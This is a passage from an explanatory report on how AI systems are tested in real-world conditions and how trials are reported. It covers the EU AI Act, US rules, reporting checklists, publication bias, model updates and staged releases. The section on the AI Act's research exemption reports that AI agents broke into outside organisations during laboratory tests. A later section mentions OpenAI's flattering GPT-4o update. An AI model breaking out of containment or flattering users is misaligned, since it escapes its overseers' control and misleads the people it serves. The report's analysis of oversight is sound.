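Tests under Article 60a keep most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent, qualified oversight and the time limit. The developer and the authority must agree on the testing plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. But the new article leaves out registration in the EU database and the condition that outputs be reversible. The second omission is realistic, because a collision can't be reversed, but it means these tests lack one of the main safeguards where a mistake can kill someone. The article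 instead requires national rules to ensure "a high level of protection", without setting limits on speed, place or the number of vehicles.

Article 60a also leaves unclear whether bystanders count as participants. If pedestrians do, the consent rule makes road tests impossible. If they don't, the rule protects passengers but not pedestrians, and national rules will have to protect pedestrians in other ways, such as California's staged permits.

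### Testing rules before product rules

The AI Act's testing rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. An amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and welfare, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

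This order gives companies an incentive to skip testing. Until December 2027, a company that wants to test a hiring tool on consenting applicants needs a plan and an approval, while a company that launches the tool without testing it this way doesn't yet have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A tool launched before that date is generally exempt afterwards too, unless its design changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. Privacy, discrimination and product safety law still apply to both companies. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk also takes effect only with the postponed requirements, so a developer might argue that the testing conditions don't bind anyone yet.

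### When a closed test gets out

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The distinction is sensible, because a company shouldn't need a regulator's permission to run a benchmark, but it becomes hard to apply when a laboratory test reaches the outside world.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, after one of its Claude models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Some lawyers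 argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI rules covers both incidents.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of December 6, the European Commission had said only that it had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

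The lawyers have a strong argument from the wording of Article 2(8). The exemption's exclusion of real-world tests doesn't clearly help the Commission, because the Act defines such a test as one that tries a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its model to attack anyone. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from *developing* them, as well as from selling or using them. That duty would mean very little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also wouldn't cover work on a model already on the market.

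The Commission has the better argument about the law's purpose. Under the lawyers' reading, a company must protect the people in a planned live test of a high-risk system but owes outsiders nothing under the Act if it fails to contain a laboratory test. The EU could settle the matter by stating that the exemption ends when a test affects people or systems outside the developer's control.

### How US rules differ

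The United States has no general law on testing AI with people, but two older sets of rules cover parts of the field. Most federal agencies follow the Common Rule, which protects people in research the agencies conduct or fund. Some universities apply it to all their research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates trials of medical devices, including some software, whoever pays for them.

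| | EU AI Act, Article 60 | US Common Rule | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests | High-risk AI systems before release | Mainly federally funded research | Medical devices under investigation |
| Who approves | National regulator | Ethics board | Ethics board, plus the FDA if the risk is significant |
| When consent is unnecessary | Some police tests without negative effects | Minimal-risk research that would otherwise be impracticable, with other safeguards | Similar minimal-risk research, and some emergencies |
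| Data after withdrawal | Participants can demand deletion | Researchers can usually keep data already collected | Researchers must keep data already collected |

The US rules handle some hard cases better than the EU rules. An ethics board can waive consent for a low-risk cluster trial that would otherwise be impossible, and consent forms must normally describe foreseeable risks. The FDA's rule on keeping data also avoids the bias that deletion can cause. The EU rule gives participants more control over their data but somewhat weakens the evidence about safety. A compromise would let researchers keep a minimal record of harm and delete the rest.

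The American system, however, has a much larger gap. A private company that uses its own money to test a hiring tool, or a chatbot that isn't a medical device, usually falls outside both sets of rules. Facebook's experiment fell into this gap. Under the Common Rule, a university using a federal grant to study a welfare algorithm would need approval from an ethics board, but a software company running the same study for a city might not, even though the applicants would face the same risk.

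## How should a field trial be reported?

Patients who join the clinics' trial of the warning tool take a small risk, partly so that others can benefit from what the researchers learn. Other clinics can use the result only if the report describes the trial in enough detail for them to judge it and set up the tool in the same way.

### What readers need to know

Suppose the clinics announce that "an AI assistant reduced treatment errors by a third". Another clinic that wants the same benefit needs to know which model and version they used, its settings, the instructions the developer gave it, and the software that links it to patient records. It also needs to know who used the tool, in what kind of clinic and with how much training, because a tool that worked for clinicians with a coach may not help those who only received one email about it.

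To judge whether the result is true, readers need to know what care the comparison group received, which outcome the researchers chose before they saw the data, and how the trial differed from its plan. For example, readers can question the exclusions in the Penda trial only because the researchers counted them. Readers also need a list of errors and harms, since an average may not show them.

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should cover, whatever the treatment. The new items include how the researchers looked for harms, how staff delivered the treatment in practice, and how patients or the public took part in planning. Authors should also describe the funder's role in the design, analysis and reporting. Writing only "funded by the supplier" is therefore not enough, because a supplier that also chose the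 people who judged the results is more of a concern than one that only provided the money.

Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the list to grade a trial's quality. A candid report of a badly designed trial could satisfy all 30 items, and readers could at least see the trial's flaws.

### A checklist for each stage

Researchers have written many more checklists for medical AI. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), a review of the field, found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting it. Four of them cover most of the route from a new model to a randomised trial:

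| Checklist | What it is for | Use for the clinics' tool |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that build or check a prediction model | A model that scores each visit's risk of an error |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early live use, including safety and how people work with the system | The pilot |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | The protocol, or plan, of a trial | The plan, before the first patient joins |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | The results of a randomised trial | The final report |

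According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a newer checklist called STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Silent trials still have no checklist of their own, and their reports often neglect users and clinical truth.

The general guidelines for trials have changed since 2020. CONSORT 2025 replaced the version that CONSORT-AI was written to extend, and the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* likewise replaced the earlier guideline for protocols, adding a section on open science. Hopewell and colleagues advise researchers to keep using the existing extensions until someone updates them. This is workable but awkward because the item numbers no longer match. For example, the description of the treatment is item 5 in CONSORT-AI but item 13 in CONSORT 2025.

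Chatbots have had their own reporting guidelines since 2025. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists January 2025 as the date for TRIPOD-LLM, which covers studies of large language models. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025), published that August, contains a checklist for studies that put questions to a chatbot and judge its answers. Under the checklist, researchers should report the exact prompts, the date and place of each query, all the answers, and which answers they judged could do harm. The date matters because a company can change a chatbot without changing its name.

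CHART doesn't apply to randomised trials, however, and TRIPOD-LLM wasn't written for them either. Researchers who randomise clinicians to use a chatbot have to combine CONSORT 2025, CONSORT-AI, an extension for cluster trials and parts of the chatbot guidelines. Reporting guidelines already overlap a lot. One study in the 2026 review found 220 different items in 15 guidelines. A single merged list for trials of language models would help researchers more than adding another framework to the existing 46.

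### Three items that are particular to AI

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general list. One covers the version of the system, which often matters. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "GPT-4" has been the name of several models that perform differently. The same model can also behave differently on a public website than through a direct software connection, because the company may add hidden instructions or a search tool to the website version.

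The exact version doesn't fully identify the system. Ko and colleagues describe a simulation in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases many times at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how much the answers vary. At the lowest temperature, the leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time when the model had the results of a physical examination. At a temperature of 1, it was right 89.4% of the time, and the average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to about 26. CONSORT-AI has no item for such settings or for the developer's instructions to the model, so a report can comply fully without giving other researchers enough information to rebuild the system.

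Under another item, researchers should report how many inputs were poor or missing, how they identified them, and what then happened to the patients. If a report on the Thai eye clinics had given only the system's accuracy on the photographs it accepted, readers would not have learned the system's main drawback, which was that it rejected many others.

Poor input is harder to define for a chatbot than for a system that reads images, because a vague message is less obviously defective than a blurred photograph. Ko and colleagues argue that the reporting item needs rewriting for this reason. But any chatbot trial could already report how many conversations began with too little information, as Bean and colleagues did, and how many people gave up or wrote in a language the system didn't handle well.

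The third item is an analysis of the system's errors, or an explanation of why the researchers didn't do one. The analysis should include errors that people caught, and how they caught them, because an error that did no harm in the trial could still do harm elsewhere. For example, if the tool warns against a correct prescription and the clinician ignores the warning, the patient is fine and the error won't appear in a list of harms. A less experienced clinician might follow the same warning.

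### How well do trials comply?

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023, mostly before language models reached clinics. Researchers ran 63% of the trials at a single site, and only 22 trials reported patients' race or ethnicity, so a hospital with different patients would have struggled to tell whether the results applied to it. Of the 63 trials published from 2021 onwards, 12 cited CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for clinical trials of AI.

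Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of more recent trials, published up to April 2026, in which people used generative AI for a medical purpose. All but one of the systems were language models.

| CONSORT-AI item | Reports that covered it fully |
|---|---|
| What the system produces | 95% |
| How its output affected decisions | 51% |
| Whether others can get the system or its code | 42% |
| Analysis of the system's errors | 36% |
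| Version | 23% |
| How researchers obtained and selected the inputs | 12% |
| How they handled poor or missing inputs | 0% |

Only 27% of the reports gave the developer's instructions to the model, which CONSORT-AI doesn't cover.

These figures are low partly because the scoring was strict. Ko and colleagues split most items into several questions and counted an item as fully covered only if the report answered all of them. For example, a report that gave the version but not whether it had changed during the trial counted as incomplete. When they gave partial credit instead, the score for obtaining and selecting inputs rose from 12% to 46%. The score for poor inputs rose only to 5%, so strict scoring does not explain why it was low.

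Strict scoring also explains why an earlier review of 65 AI trials, which Ko and colleagues cite, found typical compliance of 90%. That review also counted 37 general items, such as the trial's design, that researchers have been used to reporting for decades. Both reviews found that researchers seldom give full details of the AI version and of poor inputs, but the difference between the reviews doesn't show that reporting got worse.

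Ko and colleagues found the largest difference in reporting between trials of tools for clinicians and trials of tools for patients and other laypeople. All 23 reports in the first group explained how the output fed into decisions, compared with 6 of 38 in the second. Laypeople most need instructions on how to interpret the output, but their instructions are reported least often.

Checklists probably make reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items. In the review of generative AI, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI fully covered 64% of the applicable items, and the others covered 47%. Neither comparison proves that checklists cause better reporting, because careful researchers may be more likely to cite a checklist and to choose a journal that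 endorses one. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI were also not clearly more likely to give the full version details. Journals could easily fix that item by adding a compulsory field for the version and access dates to their submission forms.

A reporting checklist can't make up for outcomes that nobody measured. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical visit and draft the notes. Five measured time savings and clinicians' satisfaction. None used an established test of how well doctors and patients communicated, or compared results for patients who spoke different languages. One person chose the six evaluations as illustrations, and some hospitals may have measured these things without publishing them. Ekstrom recommends that organisations register an evaluation plan before a rollout, which would at least reveal such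 omissions while they can still be corrected.

### The trials that nobody sees

*Publication bias* occurs when a study's result affects its chance of being published. Han and colleagues consider it likely in their review, where 70 of the 86 trials (81%) had a favourable main result. Of the 81 trials that aimed to show an improvement, 65 (80%) succeeded.

This success rate is suspiciously high. With the usual 80% power, only about 80% of trials would succeed even if every tool worked exactly as well as the researchers hoped. If only half the tools worked, then of 100 trials, about 40 would succeed because the tool works, one would succeed by luck, and 59 would fail. If researchers published all 41 successes but only 10 of the failures, readers would again see a success rate of 80%.

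The rate also has possible explanations other than publication bias. Over 40% of the trials were in gastroenterology, and nearly all of those tested software that points out suspicious tissue on video. Such software may improve detection by more than the researchers planned for, and detection is easier to improve than patients' health. The review can't separate these explanations from publication bias because it includes only published trials.

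Publication bias also exaggerates how well tools work. In the earlier example, the clinics' tool reduces errors from 15% to 10%. With 100 visits in each group, a difference must be at least about 9 percentage points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every published trial of this size will show a benefit of at least that much, although the true benefit is 5 points, and averaging the published trials would not correct the error.

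Researchers can also publish a failed trial but draw attention to whatever went well. In the review by Han and colleagues, 16 trials had an unfavourable main result, and half of these reported a significant improvement in a secondary outcome. Some of these improvements may be real, but a useless tool tested on ten independent secondary outcomes has a 22% chance of showing a significant improvement in at least one.

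*Registration* means entering a trial in a public database before it starts, with its main outcome and planned size. Readers can then check whether the published outcome is the one the researchers chose beforehand, and reviewers can find trials that were never published. In May 2019, for example, the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov listed 62 completed trials of AI, of which only 7 had published results. Some of the other 55 had probably finished too recently to have results in print.

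Registering a trial doesn't oblige researchers to publish it. Registration also gives little protection if they register after seeing the data, which is why CONSORT 2025 lists the registration date among the items to report. A vague entry such as "quality of care" lets them pick a favourable measure later. A register also has to be public to work, and most of the EU's database of AI tests is closed to the public. Funders could do more by withholding the last payment until the results are public, whether or not they are good.

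### Outside medicine

Other fields have no agreed standard for reporting tests of AI with people. The 2026 review includes REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines wrote for science that relies on machine learning. It helps readers detect errors in an analysis, but it isn't mainly about live trials. For AI agents, the six recommendations by Kapoor and colleagues are closer to what a reader needs because they include recording every human intervention. A benefits office or school that runs a randomised trial could use CONSORT 2025 with its extension for social and psychological interventions, and add the AI items.

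AI companies describe their tests in *system cards*, which they publish with new models. These give much more space to benchmarks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour than to trials with ordinary users. When a company does describe a test with users, it may leave out basic facts. For example, OpenAI wrote that people in the A/B test of the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it, but didn't say how many people took part or how large the difference between versions was. OpenAI's account is unusually frank about the company's mistake, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a better analysis of the test would have revealed the problem.

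Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check is a better example, although the results were embarrassing. Outsiders can find out how many applications the model processed, how often it wrongly flagged different groups and why the city stopped the pilot. The city also ran further analyses for journalists and disclosed enough to show that the pilot had no comparison group.

Companies may object that full reports would reveal trade secrets. This is a fair reason to withhold the developer's instructions to a model or the details of a security flaw, but not the number of participants, the outcome, the size of the effect or the number of people harmed.

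### A model report

The following report is invented. It describes a trial of an assistant that reads benefit applications, lists missing documents and points caseworkers to the relevant rules. The caseworkers make the decisions.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the assistant reduce wrong decisions on benefit applications? |
| Registration | Public registry, five weeks before the start, with the protocol and analysis plan |
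| System | Assistant 2.3 with a named model version, fixed for the 12-week trial; settings and full instructions in an appendix; benefit rules as of March 1 |
| Users and setting | 80 caseworkers in eight county offices, each with at least six months' experience and three hours of training |
| Comparison | Within each office, chance gave half the caseworkers the assistant; the rest kept the usual software |
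| Main outcome | Share of decisions with an error, in 40 randomly chosen applications per caseworker; outside reviewers did not know who had the assistant |
| Planned size | 80% power to detect a fall from 12% to 8%, assuming an ICC of 0.02 |
| Main result | Errors in 150 of 1,560 decisions with the assistant (9.6%) and 189 of 1,600 without it (11.8%); 2.2 points fewer (95% confidence interval 5.1 fewer to 0.7 more) |
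| Harm | Eligible applicants wrongly refused: 22 with the assistant (1.4%) and 24 without it (1.5%); interval 1.2 points fewer to 1.0 more |
| Planned subgroup | Applicants with an interpreter: errors in 24 of 150 decisions with the assistant (16%) and 18 of 160 without it (11%); interval 3 points fewer to 13 more |
| Poor inputs | Unreadable scans in 218 of 3,120 applications (7%); caseworkers handled these by hand, and they stayed in the analysis |
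| The assistant's errors | 36 wrong suggestions in a random sample of 400: 20 requests for documents already in the file, 10 uses of an income limit that had changed in April, 6 others; caseworkers followed 14 |
| Deviations | One caseworker with the assistant withdrew before the start; a software fault gave the comparison group access for 37 applications, which stayed in that group |
| Money | The county paid; the supplier lent the software and could comment on the report but not change it; a university team did the analysis |
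| Planning | Six recent applicants and two advice workers, all paid, chose the harm to measure and could suspend the trial |

The researchers should conclude that the trial did not establish whether the assistant reduces errors. A press officer could truthfully announce that errors were 19% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval shows that it may have made no difference or even slightly increased them. An increase in wrongful refusals from 1.5% to 2.5% also remains possible. Before a larger trial, the county should make sure that the assistant always has the current income limits and plan to include many more applicants who need an interpreter.

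## Can trials keep up with changing systems?

Even a complete report may describe a system that nobody would choose any more. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled Penda's patients from April 22 to July 16, 2025. The tool ran on GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. The results appeared on June 26, 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), and by then OpenAI had moved on to the GPT-5 series.

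Most of the delay came after the trial. Enrolment and the 14-day follow-up took 14 weeks, and another 47 weeks passed before publication. Enrolling half as many patients would have saved about six weeks. Posting the main results two months after the last follow-up call would have saved about nine months, without making the trial less precise.

### What outlasts a model

Some findings survive an update because they concern people or places more than the model.

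| Finding | Example | After a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the connection holds | Only four of ten patients in the Chinese mountains finished a consultation | Still true until someone improves the network or the app |
| How usual care performs | Treatment failed in 2.0% of Penda's patients without the tool | Still true until care changes |
| How people report symptoms | 16 of 30 opening messages to a chatbot were incomplete | Mostly true, though a chatbot that asks questions can recover more |
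| Whether staff heed advice | Penda's officers fully followed 20% of red warnings | Needs a new check, since trust depends partly on accuracy |
| How often the system is wrong | Penda's first tool gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits | Out of date |

The Penda trial is therefore still useful to a clinic that wants the same tool with a newer model. Experts judged 92% of the red warnings appropriate, which leaves only 8% to improve. A newer model might also catch mistakes that GPT-4o missed, but officers would still have to act on its warnings. How officers respond probably matters more than which model the clinic buys.

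Habits can change quickly too. METR found that many software developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Researchers should recheck how people use a tool when it becomes much better or more familiar, even if its interface hasn't changed.

### Changing versions during a trial

A trial can include updates if the researchers set the rules in advance. Suppose the outpatient clinics plan a 12-month trial of their warning tool and expect a new model halfway through. They could register a rule that the tool switches to the new model in month seven if that model has passed a silent test on the clinics' own visits. The comparison group would continue without the tool. Platform trials in medicine are a precedent. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments, for example, added and dropped drugs while it was running.

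If a model is replaced halfway through a trial, researchers can compare each version with control visits from the same months. But if the whole trial has 80% power to detect an effect, each half has only about 51%. Combining the halves restores the power but can produce a misleading average. If the first model prevented no errors and the second prevented 30%, the combined figure would be about 15%, which is wrong for both models.

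That average may still be what a buyer needs, because a clinic that subscribes to a tool gets whatever updates the developer sends. The researchers should also report the results for each half.

### Small studies after an update

A *bridging study* is a small study that tests whether an earlier result still applies after something has changed. The term comes from drug regulation, where such studies help to extend results from one population to another. The clinics could run the old and new models on the same 400 stored visits and ask doctors, who don't know which model is which, to mark the harmful warnings. Suppose both models give a harmful warning in 6 visits, only the old one in 30, and only the new one in 12. The share of visits with a harmful warning falls from 9% to 4.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.4 to 7.6 percentage points. At five minutes a visit,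 one doctor could review all 400 in about 33 hours.

The stored visits can't show how clinicians will react to the new model's warnings, so the clinics should also turn the model on for a few clinicians for two weeks and count how many warnings each clinician sees and how many they follow.

The Penda trial didn't establish whether the tool reduced treatment failures, so a bridging study showing that a newer model is as good as GPT-4o wouldn't establish it either. Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to be 2 points worse than the one before, five updates could make the tool 10 points worse without any of them failing a study. The clinics should therefore compare every new model with the one from the trial. Since the developer may withdraw that model, the clinics should also keep its answers to the 400 visits.

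### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices generally need a new regulatory submission when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness (*FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery). They can make some of these changes without a new submission for each if the changes are listed in a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has reviewed with the device's marketing submission. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have.

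This works well for changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining the Toronto kidney model on newer scans. It is harder for a tool built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer can't predict how the next model will behave. The manufacturer could promise that any new model will pass a certain test, but a test based on the old model's mistakes may miss new ones.

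The plan also depends on the quality of its tests. In Toronto, a test on the hospital's old image files would have approved a model that flagged every new scan. A plan doesn't fill gaps in the original evidence either. Researchers could link very few authorised AI devices to a registered prospective trial, so many plans will cover devices whose benefit to patients nobody has tested.

### Releasing in stages

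A staged release limits how many people a bad update can reach. Suppose a health chatbot has a million weekly users, and the developer gives a new version to a randomly chosen 1% for a week, then to 10%, then to everyone. The old version misses an emergency for one user in 1,000. At that rate, the new version would miss about 10 emergencies in the first stage and 100 in the second. The developer decides to pause the release if it misses at least 17 in the first stage or 120 in the second. A version that is no worse than the old one has about a 3% chance of causing a pause at each stage.

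| Problem with the new version | 1% (10,000 users) | 10% (100,000 users) | Everyone (1,000,000 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fault that harms 1 user in 2,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| New fault that harms 1 user in 50,000 | 18% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| New fault that harms 1 user in a million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Missed emergencies double | 78% | Nearly 100% | No comparison group |
| Missed emergencies rise by 30% | 16% | 82% | No comparison group |
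| Users gradually stop seeing doctors | Too slow to detect | Too slow to detect | Detectable after months, if anyone measures it |

For new faults, the table gives the chance that at least one person is harmed during the week, and for missed emergencies, the chance of reaching the pause threshold. The first stage would expose about 5 people to the most common new fault, compared with 500 if everyone got the new version at once. But the developer has to find out about the fault, and if only one in ten affected users reports it, the chance of hearing about it in the first week falls from 99% to 39%.

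Each stage of a release has to last long enough for the harm to appear and for someone to count it. A one-week stage, for example, would be too short to measure Penda's 14-day outcome. The thresholds also have to cover the right harms. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering would have passed every stage of a release that relied on users' ratings.

After the full release, the developer could keep a random 5% of users on the old version for a few more months as a comparison group. It should set an end date, because those users lose out if the new version is better.

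Small organisations can't get much from this method alone. One per cent of the clinics' staff is less than one clinician, and even a full year of visits to the clinics might not reveal a fault that harms one patient in 50,000. Small organisations depend on the developer to pool reports from all its customers.

### Shared tests

Much of the work in a trial goes into recruiting people, writing tasks and agreeing on measures. Evaluators could test each new version faster if they shared that work.

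FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, plans to do this for many organisations at once. Schwartz and Waters describe a *testing sandbox* in which thousands of paid or recruited panel members would try commercial systems on realistic tasks. The sandbox would log whether members used the AI's answer, overrode it or went back to their old way of working. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks, and evaluators would score both the panel members' sessions and the scripted ones with the same rubric. A *metrics hub* would turn the results into regular indicators, such as how much rework a tool causes or how well it works in different dialects.

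A standing panel would save weeks of recruitment after every update, and the scripted sessions would show how far automated tests can replace people. But the panel would work on stand-in tasks, so it couldn't show whether patients recovered. The white paper reports no trials, defers the formulas for the metrics, and describes the infrastructure as still in development. Sponsors will pay for trials and tailored results, though the university's policies are meant to keep them from influencing the methods or publication.

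*CIRCLE*, from the same group, is a procedure for planning such tests. Schwartz and colleagues divide an evaluation into six stages: find out what people in the setting care about, design the test, run it, analyse it, explain the results to decision-makers, and monitor the system afterwards. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, apply the design stage to a hypothetical school that worries about over-reliance on AI. A chatbot marks the students' grammar quiz, and evaluators check whether students object when it marks a correct answer wrong. A school could repeat the quiz with every new chatbot, but the test has not yet been tried.

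The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested seven applications from five organisations in a pilot of its ARIA programme, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The applications had to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan a meal or plan a trip. The spoilers stood in for confidential information. Evaluators tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them fail, and with people who used them normally. NIST calls the last method field testing, but it was closer to a user study, because testers had set tasks and answered a questionnaire about how likely they were to cook the meal, not whether they had cooked it.

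NIST (2025) gives example results on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. One meal planner looked riskier with fixed prompts (6.30) than in field testing with ordinary users (2.80), while a TV application looked safer with fixed prompts (2.29) than in field testing (4.29). This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the meal planner had only eight prompts and the TV application only three, and some of the questions differed between tests.

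*Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring, warns against using the pilot to rank models because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. For the same reason, the scores are unsuitable for checking updates. If an application's score fell from 4.3 to 3.9, nobody could tell whether it had become safer or the testers had been more forgiving.

ARIA has been slow as well. In an interview published by AFCEA, a US defence technology association, the programme's lead said they expected the pilot to run through autumn 2024. The report came out in November 2025, so ARIA took about as long to publish as Penda's researchers did. In September 2026, NIST added a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. The manual should make it cheaper for organisations to run their own tests, but the results will be harder to compare if organisations choose different tasks. In July, NIST (2026)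 announced a new shared testbed that scores models on hidden data with common measures. It gives fast, comparable results, but it is a benchmark and has no users.

Evaluators can also reuse realistic tasks. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked 17 experts from the US financial industry how their organisations used AI. The experts described six uses, including support for call-centre staff and reports of suspicious transactions. A language model expanded these into 107 scenarios in three steps, and researchers checked its work after each step. All six uses were internal, so the scenarios are of little use to a bank that wants to test a customer chatbot. Published scenarios can also end up in the training data of later models, which might raise those models' scores without improving their performance in ordinary use.

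| Project | Delivered | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| FRAME | A design for the sandbox and metrics hub | Working infrastructure, exact metrics and trial results |
| CIRCLE | A six-stage procedure and a hypothetical example | Use in an actual trial |
| ARIA | A pilot with seven applications and a planning manual | Scores that include uncertainty |
| Finance scenarios | A worksheet, 107 scenarios and a draft quality checklist | A formal test of the checklist with experts, and evaluations that use the scenarios |

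A hospital cannot yet use any of these projects to find out whether a recent update made its tool worse. For now, it will learn more from a bridging study on its own cases.

### Learning after release

Some harms are so rare or slow that even an excellent trial would miss them. A long trial delays the tool for people who would benefit from it, and may end after the developer has retired the model. Software is also easier to withdraw than most products. These are good reasons to release a system early and learn mainly from how people use it.

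The objection is that this moves the risk from trial participants to the public. Participants have agreed to take part, and an independent committee can stop the trial. Ordinary users may not know that the version is new. The company that decides whether to withdraw it also earns money from it and holds the records. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether an update caused harm.

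Monitoring after release is the only practical way to find a fault that harms one user in a million, but it doesn't justify skipping a small test that would have found a fault affecting one in 2,000. Developers should learn more before release when the likely harm is serious or permanent. They can leave more to monitoring when users can easily see and undo a mistake.

### When a full trial is not worth its cost

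Some trials are impractical, such as one large enough to compare rare harms at Penda. A smaller trial can also cost more than its answer is worth. Suppose the clinics' tool costs $200,000 a year and has an even chance of being useless, and a conclusive trial would cost $300,000. If the clinics would otherwise keep the tool for one more year, the trial would save them an average of $100,000, which is less than it costs. If they would keep it for five years, the average saving would be $500,000. Frequent updates can shorten the time a result stays useful, and cheap bridging studies can extend it.

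This calculation leaves out the patients. A trial is worth more if the tool could hurt them or if hundreds of other clinics would use the result. But five clinics have little reason to pay for evidence that others will use, so a health service or public funder should pay for such a trial.

A full trial makes little sense for a tool that suggests email subject lines, or when no plausible result would change the decision about whether to deploy it. It makes more sense for hospital software that would decide which patients a doctor sees first. A newer model will always come out next year, so a hospital that waited for one that stays current would never run the trial.
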